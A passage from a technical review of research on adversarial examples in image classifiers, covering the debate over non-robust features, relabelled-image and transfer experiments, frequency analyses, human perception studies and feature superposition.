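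The result for fixed labels is below chance because the robust features point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-label version. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed labels with this concern in mind.

### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without perturbing any images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used its predictions to relabel all 50,000 training images, then discarded every image the network had classified correctly. The remaining 18,768 images all had wrong labels, but a new network trained on them classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

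In another experiment, a network trained on MNIST digits assigned digit labels to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures and labels classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly, although its training set contained no pictures of digits.

Wallace describes both results as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs, and regards the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of it. On this view, the new network learns the source network's behaviour from the labels and can do so without the perturbations.

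Engstrom and colleagues replied that, since their results hold across architectures, the new network must be learning the features that the source network uses, which is what they had claimed. For example, a half-trained network might classify a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds. Training a new network on that mistake would teach it to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

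This explains how a network can learn something useful from mistakes, but a green background is a visible and probably fairly robust signal. Wallace's experiment therefore shows that training on wrong labels does not by itself prove that a network has learned fragile signals. This objection does not apply to the fixed-label result.

A new network can also agree with the source network on ordinary data without recovering its behaviour, as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates that are always zero in such data.

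### Perturbations that teach almost nothing

Nakkiran found the same failure with real images. To attack a network f without affecting others, Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and searched for a perturbed image x that lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i, x, y),$$

where t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, while the second keeps the other ten on the true class. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. With a limit of 8/255, the results were:

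| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Newly trained network gives the target class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images gives the true class of test images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network gives the shifted class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The attacked network's predictions match the labels almost perfectly in both training sets, but the new network learned much about the true classes only from the ordinary perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that distillation alone cannot explain this difference. The attack also succeeded on nearly every image, so perturbations that fool one network and hardly affect others are common within the usual size limit.

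The second term in Nakkiran's loss may do more than remove shared signals, because it also rewards adding evidence for the true class. A perturbed dog labelled "frog" might contain extra fragile evidence of a dog, which would teach a new network to call dogs frogs. Random labels avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the original class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, so the perturbations do seem to contain very little that helps to recognise the target class.

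The column for ordinary PGD also weakens Engstrom and colleagues' argument that their network had learned more from the fragile signals than from the robust ones. Nakkiran's network gave the shifted class more often than the true one. With ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 2.5, the true class was more common, at 33.2% against 27.3% for the shifted class. Nakkiran used a smaller network and ten attack steps instead of 100, so a network's preference for fragile signals seems to depend on such details.

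Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which the only predictive signal is robust. Each image is white (+1 everywhere) or black (−1 everywhere), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A classifier that uses average brightness can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per value. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through 10,000 training images. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per value reversed its answer on almost every test image.

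A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is the average pixel value, and it must also fit 100 mislabelled images with 3,072 values each. For each of these images, training can subtract the average from the image's noise pattern and add a multiple of the result to the weights, which changes that image's score from 1 to −1 or the reverse. The classifier is still right about 99.7% of new images, because their noise hardly resembles the memorised patterns. But an attacker who changes each value by 0.01, following the signs of the combined pattern, can shift the score by about 2.8. Without the memorised patterns, changes of the same size could shift it by at most 0.01.

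Nakkiran considers the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because it admits features like the earlier edge-brightness example. Goh (2019) also constructed such "contaminated" features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a more precise definition would be valuable.

### Why perturbations can teach a new network

The 2019 discussion left open how a faint pattern could contain enough information to train a classifier. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, answered this for two-class networks with one hidden layer and training images that are almost perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network classifies an input z by the sign of

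$$f(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n, z\rangle,$$

where the x_n are the training images, the y_n are their labels (+1 or −1) and the λ_n are positive weights. The attack direction is the gradient of f, which is the sum of all the λ_n y_n x_n. A perturbation therefore adds a little of every training image from the target class and subtracts a little of every image from the other class. With thousands of images superimposed, the result looks like noise.

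A new network then trains on the perturbed images with labels t_n. Its answer is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \mu_n t_n\langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \mu_n} + \varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\right\|},$$

where the μ_n are again positive weights. The first term comes from the visible images and their new labels. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the original network's answer. If the labels are random, the contributions to the first term mostly cancel. For a test image that overlaps slightly with many training images, Kumano and colleagues show that the second term is larger by a factor of around √N, which is 100 for 10,000 images, ignoring constants.

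If every label is reversed instead, the contributions to the first term no longer cancel. Suppose the images are exactly perpendicular, with equal weights and the same length √d. The sum is then a positive multiple of

$$f(z)\left(-\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{Nd}}\right),$$

so the new network agrees with the original only if ε exceeds √(d/N). For 10,000 images of length 100, this threshold is 1. The theorem's conditions keep ε below the threshold, so the theorem explains the random-label result but not the fixed-label one. Kumano and colleagues treat reversed labels separately, with the added assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features.

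The effect also appeared in their experiments with deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ2 perturbations, new networks reached 77.1% accuracy when trained with random wrong labels and 42.8% when trained with fixed ones. With perturbations that changed only a few pixels, the accuracies were 54.9% and 16.8%, respectively.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the requirement that the images be almost perpendicular. They assumed instead that the network is so wide that training hardly changes which neurons respond to a given input. The perturbation is then a weighted sum of the training images, which grows with training time and the number of pixel values, plus a remainder that stays small and includes the effect of the random initial weights.

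Networks trained on the same images share the weighted sum even if their starting weights differ, so this part can transfer between them. The remainder differs between networks, like the untrained weights in directions that the data do not cover. Kumano and colleagues proved that the new network agrees with the original on inputs where simplified versions of the two networks' scores have the same sign and are both far enough from zero.

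The network width the theory requires grows at least as fast as the square of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, the square alone is over 9 million. In a simulation with 100 input values, however, about 100 neurons were enough. The theory also describes perturbations only as sums of whole training images, whereas deep networks compute more abstract features.

Both papers prove that the new network agrees with the original one, whether or not the original is right. For the first paper, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of random noise with random labels. They then perturbed fresh noise images to attack that network, and trained a new network on the perturbed images. With 10,000 input values and 10,000 perturbed images, the new network gave the original noise images their assigned labels 99% of the time. Nothing in that data could predict the label of a new image,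 so the perturbations must have passed on labels that the first network had memorised. The photograph experiments avoid this problem by testing on new images, where memorised labels do not help.

### Signals that only some kinds of training use

Ilyas and colleagues measured usefulness by how well a network learned to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that a truly useful feature should also help when a network learns without labels. The paper tested three methods of learning without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

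Li and colleagues trained networks with each method on images rebuilt from either an adversarially trained network or a standard one. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and tested it on ordinary images. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a share of the accuracy after training on the original images:

| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
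|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from a robust network | 88% | 79% | 90% | 83% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network | 91% | 43% | 31% | 51% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the images rebuilt from a standard network gave 65% accuracy with supervised learning and 7% to 14% with the other methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to trigger a chosen label.

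The comparison with a backdoor is misleading in one respect. The signals that supervised networks learned from the rebuilt images helped them classify ordinary test images. Learning a planted pattern does not help with this, because the pattern does not occur in ordinary photographs.

Learning these signals may also have done little to reduce the loss in the other methods. In masked image modelling, the loss is the squared error in the reconstructed pixels. A perturbation of length 0.5 has a squared length of 0.25, while the squared distance between a typical CIFAR-10 image and the average image is about 190. Ignoring the faint pattern would therefore add only about 0.1% to the error of a network that otherwise predicted the average image. In contrastive learning, the crops and colour changes applied to the two copies may destroy the pattern. Poor results with these methods therefore do not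 show that the pattern fails to predict the label.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any signal that correlates with the label, which makes these signals real features of the labelled data. But Li and colleagues' results show that these signals are much less general than the robust features, and that a network's objective strongly affects which signals it learns.

The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues made images using the fragile features of networks trained by the other methods. When the images started as random noise, those made with a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but 18.7% with supervised learning. Those made with a diffusion model gave 31.1% with diffusion and 14.1% with supervised learning.

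Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. This separation by training method was not complete. When Li and colleagues attacked a classifier through the contrastive loss, its accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but when the attack pushed the image's representation away from the original, accuracy fell to 33.2%. An explanation of transfer based on fragile signals must therefore include the training objective as well as the data.

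### Measuring which weakness an attack exploits

Crawford and colleagues developed a way to estimate whether an individual adversarial example exploits a data feature or an adversarial bug. They train four more networks with the same data, architecture and procedure as the attacked network, but with different random seeds, and average their outputs. They then measure how much this average changes between the original image and the adversarial one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of probabilities, and divide the result by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes concerned.

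A score near 1 means that the adversarial image differs from the original as much as an ordinary image of the target class would, in the ensemble's judgement. A score near 0 means that the ensemble hardly reacts, and Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign of a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that score below 0.10:

| Attack limit | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
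|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

By this measure, weak attacks on the standard network mostly exploit bugs, while strong ones hardly ever do. With adversarial training, this change happens at a higher attack strength. The adversarially trained network's high percentages count only successful attacks, so they do not mean it has more bugs overall. At an attack strength of 8/255, the network classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly, so bugs account for errors on at most about 14% of all images.

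The threshold of 0.10 is strict. Suppose the ensemble is 98% confident that a picture shows a dog, gives the other 2% to "cat", and is equally confident about ordinary cats. If an attack lowers its confidence in "dog" to 94%, the score is about 0.10. If the attack leaves the ensemble undecided between the two, the score is about 0.55. An example that scores 0.3 would therefore fool the attacked network but not the ensemble, yet it would not count as a bug in the table.

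The mix also reflects the weaknesses PGD tends to find, not every weakness a network has. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, only 0.2% of ordinary attacks score below 0.10, but for almost every image, Nakkiran's attack found a perturbation within the same limit that hardly transfers. Crawford and colleagues suggest that gradient-based attacks favour predictive features because those features shape the loss throughout training.

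Their augmentation test supports the distinction between features and bugs. After the random crops and other alterations used in training, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples were still classified as their target class, while 85.7% of those built not to transfer went back to their original class. A network that has learned to recognise a feature despite these alterations should still be fooled by an attack that uses it. The difference might be smaller for bugs that arise naturally, because Nakkiran's method also rewards evidence for the original class, which would help an image return to it.

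Sharpness-aware minimisation provides separate evidence. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It greatly reduced the share of bugs among weak attacks (see the table) and raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change per pixel needed to manipulate the features shared with the ensemble stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore seems to remove bugs without making the learned features more robust, as one would expect if bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses.

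### Why "robust" images do not produce robust networks

Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 and found 61.6% for adversarial training but 2.0% for standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network. Adversarial bugs might also explain this gap. If the rebuilt images contained only robust features, the remaining weakness of the classifier trained on them should consist of bugs.

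Their measure did not support this, since only 9.6% of successful attacks on the second network scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues then used that network to rebuild another set of images. These looked like the random images they started from with faint noise added, much as images rebuilt from a standard network do. They conclude that standard training had again produced non-robust features, because a robust feature can contain fragile components that a network can learn to use separately.

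Li and colleagues found that even the partial robustness in the original experiment may be an overestimate. They trained a network on images rebuilt from a robust network and attacked it with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5. Its accuracy was 15.7% under 1,000 steps of PGD but only 3.7% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. They argue that adversarial vulnerability comes partly from the model and that robust data alone cannot remove it. Both papers conclude that filtering the training images is not enough, but only Crawford and colleagues attribute this to training recreating fragile features.

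### Whether transfer identifies a feature of the data

Crawford and colleagues assume that a perturbation exploits a feature of the data if it affects networks trained from different seeds. The black and white images with wrong labels are a counterexample. If five linear classifiers memorise the same mislabelled images in the way described above, they end up with the same weights. An attack on one then works on the others and scores close to 1 on their measure, although the memorised noise predicts nothing about new images. Kumano and colleagues' experiment with random labels shows that neural networks can also pass on memorised information through perturbations.

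This problem arises because every network in the ensemble trains on the same images. Training each network on a separately collected set would help distinguish memorised details from signals that occur in new data. In Szegedy and colleagues' early experiment, perturbations transferred between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, so shared training images cannot explain all transfer.

The networks in the ensemble also share an architecture and a training procedure. If decision boundaries lie close to the data, as in the dimpled-manifold account, this shared design might bend them in similar directions for reasons unrelated to the labels. Testing other architectures would help check this. Transfer between different supervised architectures is evidence that a shared design is not the only cause.

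A low score can be misleading too. If the attacked network only narrowly classifies an image correctly, a slight change to a shared feature may fool it but not the ensemble. The measure would count this as a bug, which could explain part of the high share of bugs among attacks at 1/255. Szegedy and colleagues' perturbations transferred far more often when enlarged, so perturbations that rarely transfer can still point in a shared direction. A network might also learn a predictive signal that the other four miss. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when performance varies a lot between training runs.

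Training a network on the perturbations and testing it on new images checks more directly whether the perturbations contain predictive signals. Crawford and colleagues validated their measure this way, but they only compared ordinary attacks with attacks built not to transfer. They did not group ordinary adversarial examples by score and train a new network on each group, which would show whether intermediate scores also track what a network can learn.

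## What non-robust features look like in natural images, and whether people respond to them

The relabelled-image experiments test whether faint patterns help predict a label, but they do not identify the patterns. Researchers have often assumed that the patterns are fine details, which a network can measure at every pixel but a person barely notices.

### Coarse and fine detail

Spatial frequency makes this assumption testable. In a photograph of a ship at sea, the change from pale sky to dark water happens once from top to bottom, so it has a low spatial frequency. Ropes and ripples alternate between light and dark dozens of times over the same distance, so they have high frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of striped patterns, each with its own direction, strength and number of stripes. A low-pass filter removes the patterns with many stripes and leaves a blurred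 ship, while a high-pass filter removes those with few stripes and leaves faint outlines and textures on a grey background. In the earlier example of ships and aeroplanes, the difference in brightness between the top and bottom halves has nearly the lowest frequency possible, and the chessboard has the highest.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 test images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and gave each part to a standard ResNet-18. They show eight images for which the network misclassified the low-frequency part but correctly classified the high-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost like the original, while very little is recognizable in the high-frequency part. They picked these images as illustrations, so we cannot infer from them how often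 this happens.

They also trained networks on one part alone and tested them on complete images. With the same split, training on the low-frequency part gave 75.2% accuracy and training on the high-frequency part gave 10.0%, which is no better than chance. The high-frequency network had fitted 98% of its training images, but the test was harsh because those images had no low frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, one network reached over 50% from high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people. Another reached over 30% from images that looked like blobs of colour. Fine detail therefore predicts the label, so standard training rewards networks for using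 it.

Yin and colleagues then measured which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to by adding striped patterns of different frequencies to the test images, one at a time, and counting the errors. On CIFAR-10, the standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with added random noise both made networks much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Ordinary image damage gave similar results. Adversarial training raised accuracy under simulated glass blur from 56.8% to 80.2%, but lowered accuracy in simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, from 90.0% to 72.6%.

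Fragile signals occur at low frequencies as well as high ones, so filtering out the high frequencies is not an adequate defence. Several researchers proposed JPEG compression for this purpose, and it failed. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a standard network spread across all frequencies. They have more fine detail than photographs do, but an attacker who loses the high frequencies can still use the others. Wang and colleagues tried smoothing the filters in a standard network's first layer, which makes it less responsive to fine detail. Accuracy under a PGD attack with ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to only 8.6%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Their adversarially trained network scored 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% without one.

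Frequency does not fully explain how ordinary image damage, such as fog, affects classifiers either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same frequency profile as fog. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for a network trained without that noise.

### Later tests of the frequency account

Later work has mostly stopped equating fragile signals with high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call that view a common misconception and report that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset, differing markedly between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-derived datasets. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 were vulnerable at both low and high frequencies, while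 those trained on Tiny ImageNet were vulnerable mainly at low ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied the Fourier transform to a network's input gradient and report that the training method and architecture matter as well as the dataset.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a cleaner version of the experiment that trains on one part of the spectrum. It replaced the unwanted frequencies in each STL10 photograph with the same frequencies from another, randomly chosen photograph, rather than deleting them. The images kept a full range of frequencies, but only one part of that range could predict the label. Networks fitted the training images well from either part. Those that learned from high frequencies did poorly on new images, while those that learned from low frequencies did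 better and were more robust. Together with the 50% accuracy that Yin and colleagues obtained on ImageNet, this suggests that the predictive value of fine detail varies a great deal with the dataset and with the cutoff between high and low frequencies.

People and networks differ in how wide a range of spatial frequencies they use, as well as in how much they favor coarse ones. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise at selected frequencies to ImageNet photographs and measured which noise disrupted recognition. People relied on a band one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' bands were two to four octaves wide, so the highest frequency was roughly 4 to 16 times the lowest, and noise both above and below the human band impaired them. Adversarial training increased robustness but widened the band further,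 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it works simply by shifting a network from fine detail to coarse shapes.

The most direct test of that idea is *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), which compared networks pushed towards low frequencies (coarse detail) with "neurally guided" networks trained using brain data. The networks pushed towards low frequencies shifted much further in that direction, but gained less robustness than the best of the neurally guided networks, whose shift was small. Greater reliance on low frequencies therefore cannot explain the neurally guided networks' advantage.

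These results fit the definition of a non-robust feature, which depends on how far an attacker can move the feature, not on its frequency. Photographs contain less energy at high frequencies than at low ones, so fine details tend to be faint and easy to reverse. But suppose pictures of one class are very slightly redder than those of another, with the same averages and spread as in the chessboard example. An overall tint has the lowest possible frequency, yet an attacker limited to 8/255 could reverse it as easily as the chessboard.

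### Small parts of meaningful patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, classified features by how they relate to the object in the picture. A robust feature, their type A, might respond to the shape of a whole dog. A type B feature is non-robust but "entangled" with a robust one, because it responds to a small part of the same meaningful pattern, such as the texture of the dog's nose. A type C feature responds to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, such as a trace of the camera. The relabelled-image experiments cannot show whether the features involved are entangled features or artefacts, since both would help a new network classify ordinary photographs.

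Springer and colleagues separated them by combining two procedures from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on perturbed images with random labels or with fixed wrong labels, so that only fragile signals predicted the right answer. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network. Any artefact in a rebuilt image comes from its random starting photograph and does not predict the label, so a network that had learned only artefacts should score no better than chance.

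The table gives the accuracies. ImageNet-9 is a reduced-size version of the nine-class set that Ilyas and colleagues used, and ε is the ℓ2 limit on the perturbations used to adversarially train the network that produced the rebuilt images.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt, ε = 1/2 | Rebuilt, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 46.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
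| CIFAR-10, fixed wrong labels | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random labels | 49.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed wrong labels | 38.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9. Traces of robust features could explain the results with random labels. They can't explain the results with fixed wrong labels, so accuracy above chance there has to come from entangled features. On ImageNet-9 the accuracy is about twice chance. On CIFAR-10 it is only one to four percentage points above chance, but the right baseline there is probably below 10%, because the robust features pull the network towards wrong answers.

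The share of fragile signals that are entangled is harder to estimate. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random labels scored about 37 points above chance on ordinary images and 11 to 13 points above chance on rebuilt ones. Some of the difference may come from artefacts. But rebuilding also loses information unrelated to artefacts, and even a standard network's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 69.2% on the images rebuilt with ε = 1/2.

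Entanglement could explain how a perturbation can look like noise and still relate to something meaningful. Suppose a network contains a detector that compares each 10 × 10 pixel patch with the texture of a dog's nose, and that a real nose gives a response of 0.5. An attacker limited to ε = 8/255 can imprint the texture on a patch only faintly, which gives a response of 0.031. If the network adds up the responses from all positions without discarding weak ones, 16 faint imprints count as much as one real nose, and a 224 × 224 pixel photograph has room for 484. An attack also exploits many other detectors at once. Hundreds of faint, overlapping fragments of noses, whiskers and fur would not look like a dog, even though each detector learned its pattern from real dogs.

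There may be many such fragments for each robust pattern, and two standard networks may learn different ones. Springer and colleagues tested this by giving a standard ResNet-50 images rebuilt from other networks. It classified 58.3% correctly when the source was another standard network, but 79.9% when the source was a slightly robust one (ε = 1/16). Attacks that aim for a particular wrong label also transferred far better from a slightly robust network than from a standard one. Networks therefore seem less likely to share their most fragile features than their more robust ones, which limits how much transfer the most fragile features can explain.

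### Fine detail that misleads a network

Fragile signals may also mislead a network on unmodified photographs. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why their adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified some images that the standard one got wrong. These "jammed" images make up 4.28% of the ImageNet validation set, while only the standard network was right on another 10.00%. Removing high frequencies corrected the standard network's answer on 31.8% of the jammed images.

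To test whether the fine detail is misleading on its own, they combined the high frequencies of a jammed image with the low frequencies of an image that both networks classified correctly. The standard network gave the combination the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of pairs, close to the 0.1% expected from picking a class at random. When they recombined the two parts of a single jammed image, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases, so the splitting and joining did not explain why the label failed to carry over. They conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with the coarse structure of the same image.

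That conclusion fits the idea of entanglement, but the recipient images in this experiment were easy to classify. The standard network classified 85.1% of them correctly even with the high frequencies removed, so their coarse structure was strong evidence for the right class. A jammed image may be a borderline case, where a weak signal can change the classification. Transplants into images that the standard network only just classifies correctly would be a fairer test.

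Zhang and colleagues do not report a more basic comparison, between two standard networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Such networks also disagree on some images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls this disagreement "churn" and points out that accuracy does not determine it. Two networks with the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.15% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 47.7% of images. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that two architectures rarely differ in which ImageNet images they classify correctly, but even rare differences could account for much of the 4.28%.

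Some of Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that ordinary disagreement between networks matters. When they used a robust network trained against weaker attacks, with a limit of 0.5 instead of 3, the jammed share rose from 3.61% to 4.63%. Such a network should use more of the fragile signals and so avoid fewer of the errors they cause, which should lower the jammed share. Its higher overall accuracy should raise the share, but nothing in the trend suggests that the share would fall to zero if the second network were also a standard one.

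Membership of the jammed group is also unstable. A nearly invisible crop of 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the group and 873 new ones in. Some left because the robust network began to misclassify them, so the 738 is not directly comparable with the 31.8% that filtering corrected. Between architectures, the images common to two jammed groups were typically less than 15% of all the images in either. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability moves from image to image but never disappears. One would also expect this instability if many of the images lie close to a decision boundary. Filtering the images on which two standard networks disagree would show how much of the 31.8% is specific to fragile signals.

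### Whether people respond to adversarial perturbations

People do not mistake a perturbed image of a dog for a cat the way a network does, but they might still respond slightly to the perturbation. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) looked for such a response in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing people images very briefly. Thirty-eight participants saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

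The perturbations were designed to fool ten networks at once, with each image first blurred to imitate the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of view. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit, so a person could notice them. As a control, participants saw other photographs with the perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its strength and texture. The attacks worked 57% to 89% of the time against two networks not used in the design. The flipped versions changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images, so perturbations, like the fine detail in the transplant experiment, have to line up with the picture to work.

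People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), whose first experiment uses the same data, reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). On cats and dogs, only 22 of the 35 participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

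A perturbation could raise errors simply by covering up an informative part of the picture. In a version without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues still found an error rate of 13.5% for cats and dogs, against 8.9% for the control, and they accept that this covering may explain some of the original effect. The objection does not apply to a further condition in which Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" and made participants choose between those two answers. Participants chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

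Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, a participant might choose which of two almost identical pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Average bias above the 50% expected by chance |
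|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own class, or away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, or with the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, or towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most informative, because participants changed their choice according to the class in the question. Someone who just picked the sharper or less distorted picture would not have done so. Even a change of 2 out of 255 had a reliable effect, with a standardised size (Cohen's d) of about 0.2, which psychologists usually call small.

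For that smallest change, people agreed with the attack on 52% of trials in the last comparison, while a network that had not been used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. Assuming that participants guess whenever they don't respond to the perturbation, people responded on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. Inattention accounts for a little of the gap. When participants had to name what was in a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 out of 255.

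Other studies disagree about how closely people's labels for adversarial images match those of networks. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people could predict the labels that networks give a wide range of fooling images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argued that this agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance with better controls. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour. Many of these images were artificial or visibly altered, so both studies provide little evidence about how people respond to faint changes in photographs.

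The claim that people cannot perceive non-robust features is therefore too strong if it means that adversarial perturbations do not affect people at all. It is still nearly right about how people name objects in ordinary conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues also used unusual perturbations, designed to work on six networks at once and to survive rotation, shrinking and shifting of the image. This design removes most quirks of a single network and probably favours more robust signals, so an ordinary PGD perturbation made for one network may well affect people less.

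It is also unclear which features of these images people respond to. Participants preferred perturbations made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, to those made with convolutional networks. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and participants' choices correlated weakly (0.16) with the strength of those edges. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the results to subtle statistics of natural images that influence both people and networks. But a slight change in a robust feature, such as a clearer outline of an ear, could also have influenced participants' choices. No human experiment has yet used an equivalent of fixed wrong labels, in which robust features indicate one class and non-robust features indicate another.

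## Evidence from inside networks: more features than dimensions

Filtering images and testing people can show what a perturbation looks like, but not how a network stores the features that the perturbation changes. A layer with 512 neurons turns each image into 512 numbers, which mark a point in a 512-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature, such as a curve or a dog's snout, as a direction in that space. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this arrangement superposition. The overlap between directions causes interference, in which one feature partly activates another.

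### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by directions of length 1:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (0.5,\ 0.87).$$

C lies between A and B, at 60 degrees to each. To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the layer's activations with the feature's direction, subtracts 0.5 and replaces any negative result with zero. An input that contains only A gives inner products of 1 for A, 0.5 for C and −0.5 for B. After these steps, only A's result is above zero, so the network has stored three features in two dimensions without error.

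Now an attacker adds A and B to a blank input, each at strength 1. The activations are (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is the direction of C. The next layer detects C but not A or B. A strength of 0.6 each is enough to push C above the threshold.

This flaw adds little to the training loss if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. If A and B each occur independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, but an attacker can produce the combination every time.

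With many features, the nudges can be much smaller. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the reading for feature j before any threshold is

$$a_j + \sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

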